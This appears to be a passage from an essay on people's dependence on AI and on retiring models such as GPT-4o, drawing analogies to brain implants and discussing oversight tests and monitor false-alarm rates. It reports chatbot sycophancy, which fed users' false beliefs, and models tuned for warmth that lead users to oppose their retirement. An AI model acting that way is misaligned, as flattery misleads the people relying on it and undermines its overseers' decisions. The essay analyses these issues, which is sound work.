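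It also doesn't guarantee that the system understands its user. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, describe how an intention could get distorted between the brain and the world. The decoder reduces a rich state of mind to something simple, such as "no" or "unhappy", and a language model then expands it into a fluent sentence. A signal of frustration might mean that the user needs help, wants to do something else or is uncomfortable, and the model has to guess which. They see a conflict between conveying an intention accurately but clumsily and producing a polished sentence that the user may not have meant. Casey Harrell, who is obsessed with the exact word, would probably choose clumsy accuracy, but somebody with a quick errand might not. So even an entirely loyal system needs to ask its user which they prefer.

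### Keeping the AI separate

Gutoreva and colleagues want to replace the view that an AI is a distinct agent which other people must be able to inspect, limit and stop. Medicine already treats stimulators much as that view treats AI. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in neural implants, would keep this approach when a learning algorithm tunes the device. Regulators would approve a safe range of voltages, frequencies and pulse widths in advance. The algorithm could adjust the current within that range, and a clinician would review any departure from it. The maker would keep every version of the model so that clinicians could go back to one they knew worked.

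This approach doesn't depend on how the patient feels about the device, which is an advantage because the patients who felt closest to a device or a mood were not always good judges of it. It also avoids Tesink and colleagues' odd conclusion that a device that has merged with its user can no longer violate her rights. If the law keeps treating the AI as a separate product, the company that made it remains responsible for it.

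Unlike a voltage, advice has no safe range. Nobody could list in advance the safe things to say to a woman whose brother has died. But outsiders can still test how a system tends to behave, including whether it agrees with users who are plainly wrong, whether its advice favours the company's partners, and whether the latest update changed either tendency. These tests are less exact than a limit on current, and they would miss harms that depend on one person's history.

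Gutoreva and colleagues would say that AI undermines supervision by changing how the supervisor thinks. This seems right about the user but much less so about an outside examiner. The Berlin clinicians, for example, did not have implants themselves. But an outside examiner may still depend on the AI. When Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for harm, they used versions of Claude to do the rating. An examiner who relies on the system under examination could share its blind spots, so it would be better to use another company's model and have people check a sample.

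Outside checks could also become a way of overruling people. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that institutions often treat a user's account of what an AI does for her as a symptom. They object mainly to correcting how people interpret their own experience, which they distinguish from warning people about how a system behaves. Outsiders could meet much of this objection by testing the AI and not questioning its user's feelings.

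Someone who believes that minds extend into the world can still treat the AI as separate when checking it, just as opticians test eyes even though eyes are part of a person. This is the best starting point because it doesn't depend on any view about where the user's mind ends, and the duty of loyalty is a good guide to what an outside tester should look for. Mutual regulation implies that testing the AI by itself isn't enough, because some failures appear only after months of use with a particular person.

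### What the device cases suggest in practice

Before she comes to depend on an AI, a user could write down what she wants it for, which decisions she means to keep for herself, and what she currently thinks about a few things that matter to her. She should keep this record somewhere the AI can't edit it. There is good support for using such a record to notice change. Thomson's team found out that a committee chairman had become domineering because they had interviewed him before his operation and didn't have to rely on memory. There is little reason to let the record overrule her later wishes, since she may be right to change her aims. Carroll and colleagues showed how sticking to someone's first wishes can lock in a bad choice. It is also hard to know when to write the record, because heavy chatbot use, unlike surgery, has no set date. An app could suggest writing it when someone first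 asks for personal advice, though the app may already have had some influence by then.

The cases also support giving users controls they can work themselves. Leggett silenced a beep that was too loud, two of the eight patients in Berlin went back to constant stimulation, and Harrell corrects his sentences before the computer reads them out. These examples aren't experiments, but they come from three kinds of device, and in each the user knew something the designers didn't. For AI, the equivalent would be to let people choose a version of the model, turn off its memory or its suggestions, and see when something has changed.

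OpenAI has sometimes done the opposite. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2025 an executive confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This is a bit like the stimulator at the funeral, which changed what it did because of how the woman seemed to feel. There may have been good safety reasons for the switch, but users could reasonably expect the system to tell them each time.

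But some controls should be harder to use than others. One of the researchers whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed thought patients should be able to switch a stimulator on or off but not adjust it, because of the risk of abuse. By analogy, an AI could let users reduce its influence at any time but ask them to wait a day before making it more flattering. The support for this is weaker, since it rests on worries about electrically stimulating the brain's reward system, which flattery doesn't do.

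Regular periods without the system are harder to recommend as a general rule. They are a good way to test a stimulator, because many of its effects end within hours. Meier and D'Sa's plan to ask patients the same question with the device on and off relies on this. A break from AI can reveal that a skill has declined, which is worth checking because the 19 doctors' results without AI seemed to worsen. But a break won't undo a belief. Someone could take a month off and return with the same mistaken opinions, more confident in them because she thought she had tested them. A break would also be cruel for some people. It would be wrong, for example, to leave Harrell unable to talk for a week just to test whether he depends on his decoder.

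It would also help if someone else could watch for changes in the user. Relatives of DBS patients helped work out whether the settings needed adjusting, and some partners worried about changes that didn't worry the patients. Questionnaires give only weak evidence that relatives see what patients miss, but interviews give moderate evidence. Relatives also have interests of their own, as Adrian's wife did, so this person should be able to raise a concern but not decide what to do about it. A chatbot user could ask a friend to tell her if she seems different, without showing the friend any conversations. This wouldn't help some of the people who most need it, because some users in Sharma's data believed their relatives were persecuting them and are unlikely to have asked a relative to keep watch.

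A company could look for such cases itself and alert the user, but alerts can do harm. Hannah Galvin's warnings were accurate but almost constant, and she became depressed, whereas Leggett's came occasionally and told her when to take a pill. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that alerts should be rare and give the user something to do.

Because seriously harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate monitor could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 50 in every 100,000 conversations are seriously harmful, within the range Sharma and colleagues found for severe cases of handing over moral judgements or decisions, and that a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It would catch about 48 harmful conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 22 would be right. Most people who got an alert would worry for nothing or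 learn to ignore it. Bye and Kuhlmann report that chatbots already interrupt conversations with reminders to take a break. It would probably be better to alert people only when there are several signs over a longer period, and to say what the signs were.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

All of these measures depend on the AI remaining available, but the company that runs it can take it away, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

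OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days by Wu's count. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, and most users lost access to GPT-4o with no transition period (Willison, 2025). After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

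OpenAI explained in the announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, that newer models now offered more of the warmth people had asked for, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. The estimate of 800,000 people affected would be 0.1% of 800 million. Even this tiny share of ChatGPT's users could be several times the number of people known to have had DBS for Parkinson's disease.

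OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as the models shaped by user feedback. About six weeks later, it retired GPT-5.1 as well, according to its page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The same page says that old conversations continue with a newer model, so someone who returned to a long conversation with GPT-4o would get her next reply from a different model.

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other software use them, get better terms. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises them at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster removal. Versions of GPT-4o stayed in the API after February, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says the model will leave it on 14 January 2027. A determined user could in theory have kept using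 GPT-4o that way. But Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI removed the version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, and that the most recent fixed version left was from November 2024, so a user attached to the ChatGPT model would have found only older versions of it.

The evidence about what people lost comes mainly from social media. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described depending on the model for work, about 27% expressed attachment to it, and 6% did both. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow". A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai also found an association between describing a loss of choice and protesting in the language of rights, and concludes that taking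 away the choice helped turn private complaints into a movement. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people on social media write for an audience, so this sample doesn't show how most users felt.

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a smaller model related to GPT-4o to classify them. People cited attachment as a reason to keep the model, but they also argued about whether the replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI had decided reasonably. This collection is much larger, but it has the same gap, because people who switched models without complaint, or were better off afterwards, had little reason to use the hashtag. Neither collection can show whether anyone suffered lasting harm.

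*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across GPT models, suggests that research on companion apps supports interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. This seems too quick, because a person can grieve for a model and also be right that it suited her work better. Some of Lai's posts expressed both the grief and the judgement. Leggett grieved for her implant, whose warnings had told her when to take the drug that prevented her seizures.

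Users were upset again in November 2026, when OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that some of them thought the replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse.

### What companies owe people who lose a model

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, according to Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them. Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers in a pilot interview included a request for more help for users who had come to value a particular model, and Anthropic then published a page of advice for them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes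 this as the first retirement to go through the full process.

Anthropic acknowledges that people lose something when a model is retired, but its advice to them is modest. It suggests, among other things, that they try newer models once it has announced a retirement. Keeping the old model's weights doesn't help users in the meantime, because they can't run the model themselves, but it does keep the loss reversible, and Anthropic hopes to make past models available again at some point. NeuroVista's patients had no prospect of getting their implants back.

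Some of GPT-4o's supporters want more than storage. In October 2026, a campaigner called BlueBeba asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights under a suitable licence, without the training data or methods. BlueBeba compared this to handing over a finished dish and keeping the recipe, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Other people could then run the model, and OpenAI wouldn't have to. That would address one obstacle Leggett faced when she tried to buy her implant, which was that no one could have maintained it. But a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. If GPT-4o is harmful to some of its users, no one could stop that harm after publication.

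### Does withdrawal infringe cognitive liberty?

Bye and Kuhlmann make the most ambitious argument against such withdrawals. They argue that someone who regularly works through ideas with an AI may be using it as part of how she thinks. The AI need not understand anything to play this role, just as a diagram can help somebody construct a proof without understanding it. Changing the AI therefore changes the conditions under which she thinks. Cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own thinking without interference, requires the company to give a justification in proportion to what it cuts off. They think this holds even if the AI only supports her thinking and is not part of her mind, because the company is still disrupting an "active reasoning environment".

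But freedom from interference doesn't usually include a right to be supplied with something. A library that closes makes it harder for its readers to think, and they may have good reason to protest, but it hasn't interfered with their minds. Leggett's case was similar, since nobody was obliged to keep her implant running.

Bye and Kuhlmann could answer that a library's readers can get the same books elsewhere, whereas nobody else can run GPT-4o. They also point out that platforms drew people into continuous use and then withdrew the service. This gives the company a responsibility that a closing library might not have, though it doesn't quite make ending the service a violation of liberty. That responsibility is enough to support their practical demands. They want companies to keep a public register of changes to their models, with the evidence for each, and to give users a way to challenge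 a change and get reasons in reply.

None of this obliges a company to keep running an unsafe model, and there were reasons to worry about GPT-4o. Critics had called one version so agreeable that it was nearly sycophantic (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 for that reason, and Wu reports that it later listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with a different chatbot and found that false beliefs grew mostly because the AI agreed with users. If a chatbot keeps agreeing with a woman that her family is plotting against her, losing it might be a relief to everyone, perhaps eventually including her. The gambler's case is similar, since nobody thinks his doctors violated his liberty when they stopped the stimulation.

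Users' affection for a model is poor evidence that it is safe, because people tend to like flattery. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who regards the attachment itself as a safety concern, since a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead people to oppose its retirement. This concern has some merit, but it would make every objection to a model's retirement count as a symptom, which is what Bye and Kuhlmann complain about. Leggett was as attached to her implant as people become to chatbots, and it only gave her accurate information about her seizures, so we have to judge whether a model is unsafe by what it does.

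The reason for withdrawing a model should also determine how quickly it happens. If a model is dangerous, six months' notice means six more months of harm. If it is merely old or expensive, there is no such hurry. OpenAI cited low use and better replacements, which makes 15 days' notice hard to defend when developers normally get six months. If its reason was safety, it should have said so and published its evidence. Bye and Kuhlmann accept safeguards against clearly evidenced harms, so their disagreement with OpenAI would then have been about the evidence.

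Even an urgent withdrawal can be done badly. A few people with Parkinson's disease nearly died when they lost their stimulators. Nothing suggests that losing a chatbot is dangerous in that way for most people, but someone in distress who talks to nobody else might need more than a notice on a screen. A company could tell her why the model is being withdrawn, move her to a safer one that keeps what she told the old one, and direct her to people who can help. Rules can also cause sudden losses. China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI forbid companies to engineer emotional dependence, and Bye and Kuhlmann report that major platforms responded by removing their companion features altogether.

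People like Harrell have the strongest claim to continued access, because they would lose most of their ability to converse if a language model inside their device disappeared. A general promise to store old weights would not help them. Before the first patient has surgery, whoever builds a model into such a device should secure the right and the money to keep that version running.
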